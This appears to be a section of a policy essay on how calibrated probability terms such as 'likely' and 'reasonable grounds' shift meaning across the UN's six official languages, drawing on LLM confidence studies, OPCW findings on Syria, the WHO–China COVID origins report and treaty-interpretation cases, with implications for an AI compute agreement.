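An early comparison of English with Chinese is now mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE-4 on 17 expressions. GPT-3.5's estimates differed significantly from those of 123 people for 11 of the expressions, and GPT-4's did for 12. Prompting the GPT models in Chinese instead of English made little difference for most expressions, but the medians for "highly likely" were 10 points apart.

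The largest exception was "we doubt", where the two languages differed by 65 points for GPT-3.5 and 40 for GPT-4. One possible reason is that 怀疑, the usual Chinese word for "doubt", also means "suspect". If inspectors wrote that they doubted a company had exceeded its limit, a careless Chinese translation could mean that they suspected it had. Newer models may avoid this error, but the phrase is worth including in any test.

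Models also sound more certain in some languages than in others. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages, with a phrase in each answer expressing a degree of certainty. GPT-4o used strong phrases, such as "I am 100% sure", in 42% of its English answers and 80% of its Mandarin ones. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were weak, such as "I think".

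The researchers then asked bilingual people, 45 for each language pair, whether they would rely on an AI's answer to a hard geography question or look it up. Participants saw only the opening of the answer, such as "I think it's...".

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Strongly worded answers that people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
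| Product: estimated chance of relying on a wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

Japanese readers were also more willing to rely on weakly worded answers in Japanese than in English, so the model's more cautious Japanese did not protect them. The product of the two percentages is only a rough estimate, because they come from different sets of questions. In Mandarin, 18% of the strongly worded answers were wrong, but there are no figures on trust because the models produced too few weak phrases for the comparison.

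If models carry these habits into translation, a cautious English sentence could come out stronger in Chinese. Translating "likely" as 可能 has the opposite effect, because Chinese readers take 可能 to be weaker than "likely". It is therefore hard to predict without a test whether a machine's errors will make a sentence stronger or weaker.

In the most recent study, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), Terranova, Birch and Ross had GPT-5 mini write answers in English, French, German, Chinese, Italian, Japanese and Hindi with varying degrees of certainty. Ten native speakers of each language read 80 answers each and gave the lowest and highest probability the AI seemed to assign to its answer. Readings differed significantly between languages at every level of certainty, and most at the two extremes. Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most confident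 phrases, while Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the least confident ones.

None of the differences that Terranova and colleagues list is between two of the UN's official languages. This is weak evidence that English, French and Chinese readers agree, because the groups were small and the phrases were not translations of one another. The researchers also excluded anyone who gave a confident phrase a minimum below 40% or an unconfident one a maximum above 60%, which removed two of the ten Chinese readers. The rule was meant to catch careless participants, but it could also remove people with strongly regressive readings, which a study of calibrated terms needs to find.

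Terranova and colleagues also compared 23 open models' expressed certainty with their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The two matched significantly better in English than in every other language except French. Asking for a percentage instead of a phrase did not help, since the percentages matched accuracy worst of all. Printing a number beside a word helps only if the inspectors supply the number.

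### A test for all six official languages

No published test of how machines translate calibrated terms into all the official languages has come to light, and neither has an experiment on whether hedges in general survive machine translation. The studies of language models cover English, French and Chinese, but not Arabic, Russian or Spanish. A simple test would fill the gap:

1. Write 60 English sentences for each of the ten terms on the IPCC's scale. They should be new, because a system may have stored the official translations of old ones. Some should contain negatives, or a single "likely" that applies to several claims. Add sentences with an ordinary "possible" or "may", which should not receive a calibrated term.
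2. Have each system translate the sentences into the other five languages, once separately and once as parts of a long document.
3. Count the translations that depart from the official term, allowing for grammatical endings, and the number of different wordings for each term.
4. Show native readers the translated sentences without the scale, and ask for the probability that the authors meant.

Testing each term in 60 independent sentences would probably reveal all but rare errors. If a system mistranslated a term 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%.

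The two counts in the third step measure different things. Suppose a system translates "likely" with the official 可能 in 48 of the 60 sentences, with 很可能 in seven and with 大概 ("probably") in five. Its deviation rate is 12 out of 60, or 20%, and it uses three wordings. A system that used 很可能 every time would have a deviation rate of 100% but only one wording. Locking the official terms before translation would reduce both figures.

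The readers are necessary because an official term can itself be misleading. In experiments by Harris and colleagues, Chinese readers put 可能, the official term for "likely", at 50% and 很可能 at 70%. A machine that wrongly translated "likely" as 很可能 would therefore bring readers without a table of definitions closer to the intended range, but it would mislead anyone who looked the term up. The researchers should randomly give readers of the same language either the machine's wording or the official term. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points, reliably detecting a 5-point difference would take about 250 readers per version.

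The test should also include translations by people, some working from scratch and some correcting a machine's draft. The comparison would show whether revision by a second person catches the errors that matter.

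## Probability words in UN findings on violations and disputed events

The closest precedents for an AI breach finding are reports on whether a state used a banned weapon. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty against chemical weapons, has published several about the war in Syria, and the UN Secretary-General has passed them on to the Security Council. Unlike an IPCC summary, a report on a chemical attack may accuse a particular government, which will read it in its own language and has a motive to contest the wording.

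The OPCW divides the work between two teams. Since 2014, its Fact-Finding Mission has examined whether anyone used toxic chemicals as weapons in Syria, but its mandate does not include identifying who did. Since 2019, an Investigation and Identification Team has looked for those responsible. The mission expresses uncertainty with words such as "likely", while the identification team uses the legal phrase "reasonable grounds to believe".

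### Three English terms without a scale

Four of the mission's findings concern chemical attacks on the village of Ltamenah and the city of Saraqib, both in northern Syria. The chemicals were sarin, a nerve agent, and chlorine, an industrial gas that damages the lungs. The OPCW (2017) reported first on the last of three attacks on Ltamenah, and the OPCW (2018) then reported on Saraqib. Its report on the other two Ltamenah attacks followed a month later and is attached to the United Nations' *Letter dated 19 June 2018 from the Secretary-General* (2018).

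| Attack | Finding | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, 24 March 2017 | sarin "very likely used" | six interviews; no hospital records |
| Ltamenah, 25 March 2017 | chlorine "very likely used" | gas cylinders that broke open on impact |
| Ltamenah, 30 March 2017 | sarin "more than likely used" | ten interviews; hospital records for seven people; sarin in samples |
| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | chlorine "likely used" | 19 interviews; medical records for 11 people; two gas cylinders |

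The OPCW gives no numerical range for any of these terms in its summaries or methodology sections, and it does not list the terms in order. It refers readers to earlier reports for a full account of its methods. Nothing in these reports calibrates the terms, although the terms look like steps on a likelihood scale.

"More than likely" is the hardest phrase to translate into a number. A reader using the IPCC's ranges could put its minimum probability at 66% by taking it literally as anything above "likely", at 90% by taking it as an idiom for something like "very probably", or at 50% by equating it with the IPCC's similar phrase "more likely than not".

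The evidence does not settle whether "more than likely" is stronger or weaker than "very likely". The mission interviewed more people about the 30 March attack than about the 24 March attack, and it obtained hospital records only for the later one. That would suggest "more than likely" is at least as strong. But in its summary of the 30 March attack, the OPCW states that limitations in some of the evidence kept it from determining the use of a chemical weapon "with absolute certainty". Its summary of the 24 March attack has no such caveat.

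The wording for Saraqib is just as puzzling. The mission interviewed more people there than in any other case and examined the cylinders itself, yet it chose the weakest term, "likely". It also found chemicals that chlorine and natural sources could not explain, and some of the patients' symptoms did not fit pure chlorine. The OPCW does not say whether these findings are why the mission chose "likely". A government accused of such an attack could fairly ask what separates "likely" from "very likely", and the answer is not in the reports.

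Distinctions between levels of probability can disappear even without translation. The American broadcaster VOA (2018) quoted "very likely" in its opening sentence about Ltamenah. It then reported that sarin was "probably" used on 24 March and that chlorine was "likely" used the next day. Someone who read only the later sentences would assign the chlorine attack on Ltamenah's hospital the same level of probability as the one on Saraqib.

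### The Ltamenah findings in six languages

The first report of the OPCW's identification team (2020) quotes all three of the mission's findings on Ltamenah, so its translations show how each official language expresses them. The Russian version is the OPCW's *Первый доклад Группы ОЗХО по расследованию и идентификации* (2020). The Chinese version reached the Security Council with the United Nations' *2020年4月15日秘书长给安全理事会主席的信* (2020). The table also draws on the OPCW's French, Spanish and Arabic texts (all 2020).

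| Language | 24 and 25 March: "very likely" | 30 March: "more than likely" | Which sounds stronger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | very likely | more than likely | unclear |
| French | très probablement (very probably) | plus que probablement (more than probably) | unclear |
| Spanish | muy probable (very probable) | lo más probable (the most probable thing) | unclear |
| Russian | с высокой вероятностью (with high probability) | с крайне высокой вероятностью (with extremely high probability) | 30 March |
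| Chinese | 很有可能 and 很可能 (both "very possible") | 很可能 (very possible) | neither |
| Arabic | من المرجّح جدا (very likely) | بما يفوق الترجيح (beyond likelihood) | unclear |

Only the French translation follows the English closely, including its ambiguity. The Russian translators removed it by adding "extremely", which makes the finding on 30 March clearly stronger than the other two. They may have guessed the mission's intention correctly, but nothing in the English supports such a strong word. A Russian diplomat would conclude that the OPCW was most certain about 30 March, the one attack about which it says in its summary that it is not absolutely certain.

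The Chinese report does not preserve the difference between the two terms. It uses 很有可能 in the finding on 24 March and 很可能 in those on 25 and 30 March, but the two phrases mean the same thing, and a later paragraph repeats the finding on 24 March with 很可能. The translators seem to have varied the wording for style, which is confusing in a finding, where readers look for differences of degree.

The Spanish phrase *lo más probable es que* is an everyday way of saying "most likely", but it literally compares one possibility with the others. Suppose investigators gave four explanations probabilities of 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%. The first would be *lo más probable*, although it would probably be false. A lawyer for the accused state could argue that the Spanish finding means only that one explanation is more probable than each of the others, a reading that the English "more than likely" does not allow.

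The Arabic matters most here because it is Syria's language. The phrase من المرجّح جدا is a natural translation of "very likely", but the IPCC's Arabic summary uses it for "extremely likely", so a reader of both bodies' reports would see the same phrase used for two different English terms. The phrase بما يفوق الترجيح is less familiar. The noun ترجيح refers to judging that one side outweighs the other, so the phrase could mean slightly more than that or much more.

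Readers of the other languages also had to wait. The OPCW distributed the English report on 8 April 2020 and the Russian version on 5 May. By then, the English wording had shaped the news coverage.

The labels on the documents leave the status of the translations unclear. In the Security Council's Chinese copy, a note describes the OPCW report as an original in all six languages, but the OPCW cover page just below it lists English as the original. A state that preferred the version in its own language could cite the note, while its opponents could cite the cover page.

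### When "likely" decides whether an investigation can start

The word "likely" also has a legal function in these reports. In 2018 the treaty's member states decided that the identification team could investigate attacks for which the mission had found "use or likely use" of chemical weapons. The team started with 39 such attacks. It set aside six for which an earlier joint investigation by the OPCW and the UN had named those responsible, which left 33.

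Four of the translations express this threshold with their ordinary word for "likely". The French has *emploi probable*, the Russian has вероятное применение and the Spanish has *probablemente*. The Arabic uses a verb from the same root as the IPCC's term for "likely". The Chinese version gives the threshold as 很可能 where the United Nations document quotes the member states' decision, but as 可能, which can also mean "possible", where it explains the mandate a few paragraphs later.

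On the IPCC's Chinese scale, 很可能 would require a probability of at least 90% and 可能 at least 66%. Chinese readers in experiments by Harris and colleagues typically put the two terms at 70% and 50%. The gap between the terms is large on either basis, and it affects cases such as Saraqib, where the mission found only that chlorine was "likely" used. That finding meets the condition in English, but in Chinese it meets the lower version and arguably not the higher one.

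The identification team took up the Saraqib case and found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped the chlorine, according to Global Issues' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon* (2021). A government in Syria's position could use the Chinese text to argue that the team should not have opened the case.

An AI agreement could easily create the same problem. If it allowed inspections of a data centre once a technical panel found a violation "likely", the translation of that word would help determine when inspectors could demand entry.

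### "Reasonable grounds to believe"

The OPCW's identification team reports "reasonable grounds to believe" that something happened, for example that a Syrian aircraft dropped a sarin bomb on Ltamenah. It does not grade its conclusions by likelihood. The OPCW defines this standard as a sufficient and reliable body of information that would allow "an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe" that someone was involved. It calls this the usual practice of international inquiries and lists examples from Myanmar, South Sudan, Burundi, Eritrea and North Korea, among others.

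The OPCW attaches no percentage to the phrase, but its comparisons suggest a fairly low standard of proof. It likens the standard to "reasonable suspicion" and to what the International Criminal Court needs for an arrest warrant, which is far less than a conviction requires. Yet the OPCW also describes its conclusions on Ltamenah as "the only ones that could reasonably be reached" from the information as a whole, which sounds much stronger than a suspicion. Supporters of sanctions could quote this description, while the accused government could quote the comparison with an arrest warrant.

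Others have restated the finding in stronger terms. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017* states that the OPCW "concluded with confidence" that Syria's air force was responsible. The OPCW encourages such readings by calling reasonable grounds a "degree of certainty", a label that all six versions keep in some form.

Using two vocabularies also makes it hard to compare the two teams' findings. On the same evidence, the claim that a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on Ltamenah cannot be more probable than the claim that someone used sarin there, because the first implies the second. Suppose the probability that someone used sarin is 90%, and the probability that Syria was responsible if so is 80%. The probability that Syria used sarin is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. A reader who sees "very likely" in the mission's report and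 "reasonable grounds" in the later one cannot tell whether "reasonable grounds" means something like 72% or a higher figure based on new evidence.

The translations of "reasonable grounds" agree more closely than those of the probability words. The French and Spanish wordings in the table come from the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, because the OPCW cites the statute's rule on arrest warrants as a parallel. The other wordings come from the OPCW's report on Ltamenah.

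| Language | Wording | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| French | motifs raisonnables de croire | reasonable grounds to believe |
| Spanish | motivo razonable para creer | reasonable ground to believe |
| Russian | разумные основания полагать | reasonable grounds to suppose |
| Chinese | 有合理的理由可以相信 | there are reasonable grounds on which one can believe |
| Arabic | الأسس المعقولة | reasonable bases |

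Lawyers have used the phrase in many treaties and inquiries, which has probably helped to settle its translation. The phrase also has no adverb of degree for a translator to strengthen or weaken. The Russian verb полагать is a little softer than "believe", but no version changes the meaning to proof or mere possibility.

The language versions no longer match when the wording changes slightly. In 2013 the Security Council ordered Syria to give inspectors access to anyone the OPCW "has grounds to believe" is important for its work. OPCW quotes the French version of the resolution as *des motifs de croire*, which matches the English, but its Spanish report has *motivos fundados*, or "well-founded grounds". A state that wanted to keep a witness away from inspectors could use the Spanish to demand that they first prove their grounds were well-founded.

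The OPCW's team has to identify the "perpetrators" of chemical attacks, and a footnote in the OPCW report compares what that disputed term implies in all six languages. The English, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish words can all suggest criminal guilt, while the Arabic refers only to those who used the weapons. Because the team is not a court, the OPCW adopted a meaning without criminal guilt for all six versions. A similar footnote on "likely" would have revealed the two Chinese thresholds.

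### What Syria disputed

Besides objecting to the wording, Syria joined some other states in refusing to recognise the identification team, and it categorically denied using chemical weapons. It also argued that armed groups had an interest in fabricating attacks and blaming the government. The team treated staging as one of four possible scenarios and received the names of people suspected of staging attacks. The OPCW found no evidence linking those people to the attacks on Ltamenah.

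The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2020) reported that Syria also denied the 2020 findings. The OPCW had created the team after Russia, Syria's ally, blocked an extension of the earlier joint investigation with the UN.

There is no known dispute over the translation of "likely", "very likely" or "reasonable grounds" in these reports, but this is weak evidence that the wording is safe. A government that rejects an investigation altogether gains little by arguing about the translation of a word, since it would then seem to accept the rest of the report. A state that has agreed to inspections, wants to remain in the agreement and hopes to avoid sanctions has more reason to argue, because a weaker word in one official version could let it dispute the finding without challenging the inspectors' authority.

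Syria might also have had little use for the Arabic text in its dealings with the OPCW. The report's annex reproduces the OPCW's letters to the Syrian authorities in English, even in the translated versions of the report. Officials who conduct a dispute in English may never compare the translations, which are all that journalists and the public at home read.

### The WHO–China study of the origins of COVID-19

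Syria had no part in choosing the OPCW's words, but China helped choose the terms used in its joint study with the World Health Organization (WHO) on how the virus that causes COVID-19 first reached people. In the study, published in March 2021, Chinese and international experts rated four possible pathways on a five-step scale: "extremely unlikely", "unlikely", "possible", "likely" and "very likely". They did not assign numerical ranges to the steps.

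| Pathway | English rating | Chinese rating |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from an animal | possible to likely | 可能至比较可能 (possible to fairly possible) |
| Through an intermediate animal | likely to very likely | 比较可能至非常可能 (fairly possible to very possible) |
| Through frozen food | possible | 可能 (possible) |
| Through a laboratory incident | extremely unlikely | 极不可能 (extremely impossible) |

The pathways keep their order in Chinese, and in one respect this scale works better than the IPCC's, because it uses 可能 only for "possible" and has a separate phrase, 比较可能, for "likely". In an IPCC summary, however, 可能 means a probability of 66–100%. A reader who applied that definition to the frozen food theory, which Chinese officials had promoted, would think the experts had rated it likely when they had rated it only "possible".

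The Chinese for "extremely unlikely", 极不可能, seems to rule out a laboratory incident, just as it seems to rule out events in the IPCC's Chinese summary. Without a range, the English could mean one chance in 20 or one in a million, and that difference determines whether further investigation is worth the effort.

The ratings also cannot all be probabilities of the kind the IPCC uses. The four pathways are competing explanations of the same event, so their probabilities should not add up to more than 100%. If "likely" meant at least 66%, the intermediate-animal pathway, which was rated at least "likely", would leave at most 34% for the other three together. Direct transmission could not then be "likely" as well, although its rating goes up to "likely". The experts may have judged how plausible each pathway was on its own, without dividing 100% among them. Giving a numerical range for each term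 would have required them to say whether they meant probabilities or separate judgements of plausibility.

The laboratory rating became the most disputed part of the study. On the day of publication, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the team had not assessed this pathway extensively enough and that all hypotheses remained open. His objection concerned the evidence behind the rating, not its translation, and no dispute over the Chinese wording is known.

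Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international experts, later described the negotiations in a documentary on the Danish channel TV 2. He said the Chinese side at first opposed any mention of a laboratory, then accepted the topic on condition that the report not recommend specific studies of it. Asked whether China had insisted on "extremely unlikely", he said the team had chosen this category in the end and that it did not mean impossible.

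## Which language version of a finding prevails

When governments quote different language versions of a text against each other, which version prevails depends first on whether the text is a treaty or a report. States negotiate a treaty and usually agree that its language versions are equally authentic, meaning that all of them have the same legal force. A report normally has one original, and the other versions are translations of it. An agreement to limit computing power would be a treaty and the inspectors' finding of a breach would be a report, but the word "likely" could appear in both.

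For its own documents, the UN takes a position between giving priority to the original and treating all language versions as equal. Its editors work on the original because, as the United Nations explains in its Editorial Manual, "one editor saves five translators" from each having to solve the same problem. But in the manual the UN also expects editors to uphold the General Assembly's mandates on equal treatment and equal authenticity of the languages. A diplomat could cite the manual for either view of the Arabic or Chinese version of a report.

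### UN rules on originals, distribution and corrections

UN documents usually name their original language on the first page. If the label is wrong, the UN can issue a correction using the standard wording in its *Corrigenda and reissues*. A correction could have cleared up the conflicting labels on the Chinese copy of the OPCW's report on Ltamenah. But the label is only evidence of which version the authors wrote, and the rules on corrections don't make the original prevail over the translations.

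All six versions should come out at the same time. In the UN General Assembly's *Multilingualism* (2024), a resolution on the UN's use of languages, member states again asked "with concern" that the Secretariat strictly respect this rule. They also regretted that Security Council press statements appear only in English and French. Two years later, the sponsor of the next such resolution told the UN that it noted with deep concern how the UN's cash shortage was affecting multilingualism. Translations of a breach finding could therefore come late despite the rule, as the IPCC's and the OPCW's translations did.

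The UN corrects a document by publishing a corrigendum, a separate sheet with instructions in the form "For X read Y". If only one version contains the error, the UN issues the sheet in that language alone. A Chinese-only corrigendum could replace 不可能 ("impossible") with 不太可能 ("unlikely") in a breach finding within days, but someone quoting the other five versions would have no reason to notice the change.

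The UN does not issue a corrigendum just for a minor typographical error, but a single missing character in Chinese can change 很可能 ("very likely") to 可能 ("likely"). The UN can also reissue a whole document to correct technical errors. The new version keeps the old date and reference number and adds an asterisk. Later citations leave out the asterisk, so they do not show which version the citing author read.

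Speeches follow a different rule. According to the record of the UN General Assembly's *107th plenary meeting* (2024), delegations should correct speeches only in their original languages. An ambassador who responds in Arabic to a breach finding can correct the Arabic record, but not the English translation that most colleagues will quote.

### Article 33, step by step

For treaties, the rule is in Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work. The Law Council of Australia's *Navigating the complexities of language and cultural interpretation in international law* summarizes its main points, which a tribunal would apply in this order:

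1. **Equal authority.** Each authenticated version has the same authority, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree that one of them prevails. A translation that the parties did not authenticate has no such authority.
2. **Presumed same meaning.** The tribunal presumes that a term means the same in every authentic version. It can therefore work from one version until someone points out a difference.
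3. **Ordinary interpretation.** If the versions seem to differ, the tribunal tries to remove the difference with the rules it would use for any treaty. Under Article 31, it looks at the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose.
4. **Reconciliation.** If a difference remains, the tribunal adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

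In the third step, a term has a "special meaning" if the parties intended one, according to the English text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1987), East Germany's law gazette. A calibrated probability word is a good example. Under Article 32, a tribunal may also consult the preparatory work, meaning the drafts and records of the negotiations, to confirm a reading or to find one where the text is ambiguous or leads to an absurd result.

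Under the article, if five texts have "unlikely" and the sixth has "impossible", the five do not prevail by majority, although their agreement may persuade a tribunal that the sixth contains a mistake.

Practice is less orderly than the four steps suggest. A commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 37* notes that courts often favor the clearer text or the one in the language they know best. Condon, in *Plurilingual Interpretation in WTO Panel and Appellate Body Reports*, found that the World Trade Organization's practice "diverges significantly" from Article 33, although its agreements are authentic in English, French and Spanish. Martino, in *Determining Indeterminacy*, argues that the presumptions of equality and same meaning give only a "veneer of certainty". States drafting an AI agreement should therefore check the scale in each language before signing rather than rely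 on Article 33 to resolve discrepancies later.

### "Ought" and *doivent* in the LaGrand case

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, applied the rule in a case where the language versions differed in the strength of a word. Karl and Walter LaGrand were German brothers sentenced to death in Arizona. The American authorities had not told them of their right to consular help, and Germany sued the United States after Karl was executed. On 3 March 1999, the day set for Walter's execution, the ICJ issued an order that the United States "should take all measures at its disposal" to prevent it until the court had decided the case, but Arizona still executed him.

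Whether the order was binding depended on Article 41 of the court's Statute. The International Court of Justice (2001) compared the article's French and English texts. In French, the court may *indiquer* ("indicate") which provisional measures *doivent être prises* ("must be taken"). In English, it may "indicate" measures that "ought to be taken", and the next paragraph uses the phrase "measures suggested". The United States argued that "ought" and "suggested" were not the language of obligation.

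The court first established that neither version prevailed. The Statute is part of the UN Charter, whose French and English texts are equally authentic, and neither document has a rule for resolving conflicts between the two versions. The court therefore applied the fourth step of Article 33, which it considered binding on all states as customary law.

The Statute of the International Court of Justice is meant to let the court settle disputes by binding decisions. A final judgment would have little effect if a state could destroy the subject of the case while the judges were still considering it. The court therefore concluded that provisional measures must be binding, which matches the stronger French wording. Its press release, *LaGrand Case* (2001), notes that this was the first time the court had ruled on the question.

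The judges mentioned that French had been the original language of Article 41 in 1920, which could suggest that "ought" was only a weak translation of *doivent*, but they did not base their decision on this. They also thought the drafting history unnecessary, but reviewed it to check that it did not contradict their conclusion.

| Stage in 1920 | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal by the Brazilian jurist Raul Fernandes | the court *pourra ordonner* | the court may "order" |
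| Drafting committee | *indiquer*; measures that *doivent être prises* | "suggest"; measures that "should be taken" |
| Final text | *indiquer*; measures that *doivent être prises* | "indicate"; measures that "ought to be taken" |

The drafters had rejected *ordonner* because the court had no means to enforce its decisions. The judges replied that a decision can be binding even if nobody can enforce it. "Measures suggested", one of the phrases the United States relied on, was left over from the earlier English draft. The drafters had replaced "suggest" in the first paragraph but left it in the second, probably by oversight.

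The court found that the United States had breached the order, because its government had done little more than forward the text to Arizona's governor. A man's life had depended on a duty that the parties could dispute because of a word unchanged since 1920, and the court did not rule until two years after his death. A dispute over "likely" in an AI agreement could take just as long, while a training run might last only months.

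In this case, "ought" can express a duty, so the English text could carry the French meaning without much strain. Versions are harder to reconcile when one uses a word that excludes the other's meaning.

### "Material breach" and *violation patente*

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441*, adopted in November 2002, gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. Its first paragraph states that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of earlier resolutions. The term "material breach" comes from Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, where it means rejecting a treaty altogether or violating a provision essential to its purpose. Such a breach can entitle other parties to suspend or end the treaty.

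The French versions of the two texts, however, use different terms. Article 60, as printed in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad's *Convention de Vienne sur le droit des traités* (1972), has *violation substantielle*. The first paragraph of the resolution, as quoted in Arcari's *L'intervention armée contre l'Iraq et la question de l'autorisation*, has *violation patente*. The UN Security Council's *4644e séance* (2002), the French record of the meeting at which the Council adopted the resolution, contains both terms.

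| Text | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, Article 60 | material breach | *violation substantielle* |
| Resolution 1441, paragraph 1 | material breach | *violation patente* |
| American ambassador's speech | material breach | *violation substantielle* |
| British ambassador's speech | material breach | *violation patente* |

"Material" describes how serious a breach is, whereas *patente* means "obvious", which is closer to a statement of certainty. A breach can be obvious but trivial, such as a report submitted a day late, or serious but well hidden, such as a secret training run. The translation therefore changed the kind of judgment expressed, not just its strength.

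The term mattered because the United States used it to justify the 2003 invasion. In a letter to the Security Council, the United States argued that a material breach "removes the basis of the ceasefire and revives the authority to use force" granted in 1990. Olivier Corten, a Belgian lawyer, quotes the letter in a 2003 article. He and Arcari both reject the argument, mainly because the Council uses a standard phrase, "all necessary means", when it authorizes force. The resolution did not use that phrase to authorize new action, and it required inspectors to report further violations to the Council.

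The two scholars quote different French texts of paragraph 4, which deals with such violations. In English, the Council would receive the reports "for assessment". Arcari quotes *aux fins de qualification*, which in French legal usage means deciding what the facts amount to in law. That wording gives more support to the view that only the Council could decide whether a new breach was material. Corten quotes *aux fins d'évaluation*, which is closer to the English, and has *violation substantielle* where Arcari has *violation patente*. One of them may have used a provisional text.

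Article 33 does not strictly apply here, because a Security Council resolution is not a treaty. In its 2010 opinion on Kosovo, the ICJ accepted the Vienna Convention's general rules of interpretation as guidance for resolutions, but added other factors, such as Council members' statements when they adopt the text. On that approach, the American ambassador's speech is useful evidence for the technical meaning, because his government had helped write the draft and he introduced "material breach" as a legal term.

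A tribunal could also try to satisfy both versions by requiring a breach that is serious and obvious. That would be a poor compromise for an AI agreement, because developers who break a computing limit have a strong incentive to hide it. The most serious breaches could then be the least obvious, and a state could escape the consequences by concealing its violation well.

### "Unlikely" in English, "impossible" in Chinese

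Suppose states annex a likelihood scale to an AI treaty with six equally authentic texts. They copy the IPCC's wording, so the English text has "unlikely" and the Chinese text has 不可能 ("impossible"). Both texts show "0–33%" beside the term.

At the first two steps, neither version prevails, and the tribunal presumes that the terms mean the same. If a party then cites a dictionary to support the everyday Chinese meaning, the tribunal moves to the third step. The range shows that the parties gave both words a special meaning, a probability of 0–33%. This removes the difference between the versions, so the tribunal doesn't need the fourth step. If inspectors find a breach "unlikely", the accused state cannot claim that they have legally ruled it out.

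Without the range, the result is much less certain. The rest of the Chinese scale would help, since reading 不可能 as "impossible" would make "impossible" more likely than "almost impossible". The drafting history might also show that negotiators worked from the English. A tribunal could well conclude that 不可能 means "unlikely", but it would still not know whether the upper limit is 33%, 20% or 45%.

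If those arguments did not resolve the difference, the tribunal would have to turn to the treaty's purpose. The table shows how this might work for two possible clauses, assuming that the inspectors put the relevant probability at 20% and that the purpose is to detect secret training runs.

| Clause | With "unlikely" | With "impossible" | Reading that favours detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors must close a case if a breach is … | they close it | they keep it open | "impossible" |
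| Inspectors may enter a site if it is … that its chips have a permitted use | they may enter | they may not enter | "unlikely" |

A word from the same scale would need opposite meanings in different clauses to serve the same purpose. A tribunal that wanted one meaning for the whole treaty would have to weigh the clauses against each other, and two tribunals could reasonably disagree.

An older approach would also favor the mistranslation. In the Mavrommatis case of 1924, the ICJ's predecessor preferred the narrower reading of two equally authoritative versions if that reading was consistent with both. Anything impossible is also unlikely, so the mistranslation, "impossible", is the narrower term.

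Printing the range avoids these problems, but it leaves others:

- **Zero.** The range of 0–33% includes 0%. A party could argue that "impossible" is compatible with the number, and that inspectors who chose 不可能 meant the bottom of the range. The separate term for 0–1% is a good answer, but a scale with overlapping ranges makes the answer weaker.
- **The ordinary word.** The treaty might excuse a state from a deadline if meeting it is "impossible". The natural Chinese is again 不可能. If the scale applied to the whole treaty, the Chinese text would seem to excuse a state whenever it had less than a one-in-three chance of meeting the deadline. The parties would need to limit the scale to probability findings.
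- **The report.** Article 33 covers the treaty and its annex, but not a later finding. If the report's translators wrote 不太可能, a better phrase that is missing from the annex, readers could dispute whether it carried the official range at all.
- **The evidence.** A range fixes what inspectors mean by "unlikely". It does not show that they were right to put the probability there.

States can also correct a treaty after signing it. Article 79 of the Vienna Convention covers mistakes and mismatches between language versions. The depositary, the official or government that keeps the original, proposes a correction and sets a deadline for objections. If nobody objects, the correction takes effect and normally counts as having been there from the start. If a state does object, the depositary can't simply make the change. A word is therefore much easier to correct before a dispute, when nobody knows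 whom the mistake will help, than after a finding that depends on it.

### One governing language or equal versions

States can avoid much of this by naming a governing language, the one whose text prevails if the versions differ. The 1919 Treaty of Saint-Germain between the Allies and Austria was written in French, English and Italian. The French text generally prevailed, but the French and English texts had equal force in the parts on the League of Nations and on labour.

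The main advantage of a governing language is that inspectors, governments and judges would all know which sentence to examine, and the accused state could not search six versions for the weakest verb. It also matches how people write reports, since drafters can usually explain why they chose a word in the original but not why a translator chose its equivalent. If courts tend to favour the language they know best anyway, as the commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention suggests, agreeing on that language in advance is more honest.

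But a governing text can itself be ambiguous. In 1965, Japan and South Korea signed a treaty establishing normal relations. It was written in Japanese, Korean and English, and the English text prevails if they differ. Article II describes the treaties by which Japan had taken control of Korea as "already null and void". South Korea takes this to mean that they were void from the beginning, while Japan holds that they were valid at the time and lost their force later. "Already" allows both readings, so the English text did not resolve the disagreement. "Likely" without a range would be as unclear in a governing text as in a translation.

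A governing language also favours the states that use it. That language would probably be English, and German and Korean accountants tended to read strong English probability terms as weaker than the corresponding terms in their own languages. A government might have to accept sanctions because of a word its officials understood less precisely than their accusers did. It would also have to defend the decision at home, where most people would read the translation.

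That is one reason why large multilateral treaties usually give all their official language versions equal authority. The UN Watercourses Convention, on rivers and lakes shared by several countries, has six equally authoritative texts, and so does the Chemical Weapons Convention. The UN General Assembly describes the equality of the official languages as "of paramount importance", so a proposal to make the English text of a global AI agreement prevail would probably meet strong opposition. Equal versions can also help to clarify one another, as the French text did in the LaGrand case.

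Language versions with equal legal standing do not always get equal attention, though. The Vienna Convention is authentic in Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, but the Dutch treaty series printed only the English and French texts, with a note that it had left out the other three. Arabic was not yet an official UN language in 1969, so the convention has no authentic Arabic text.

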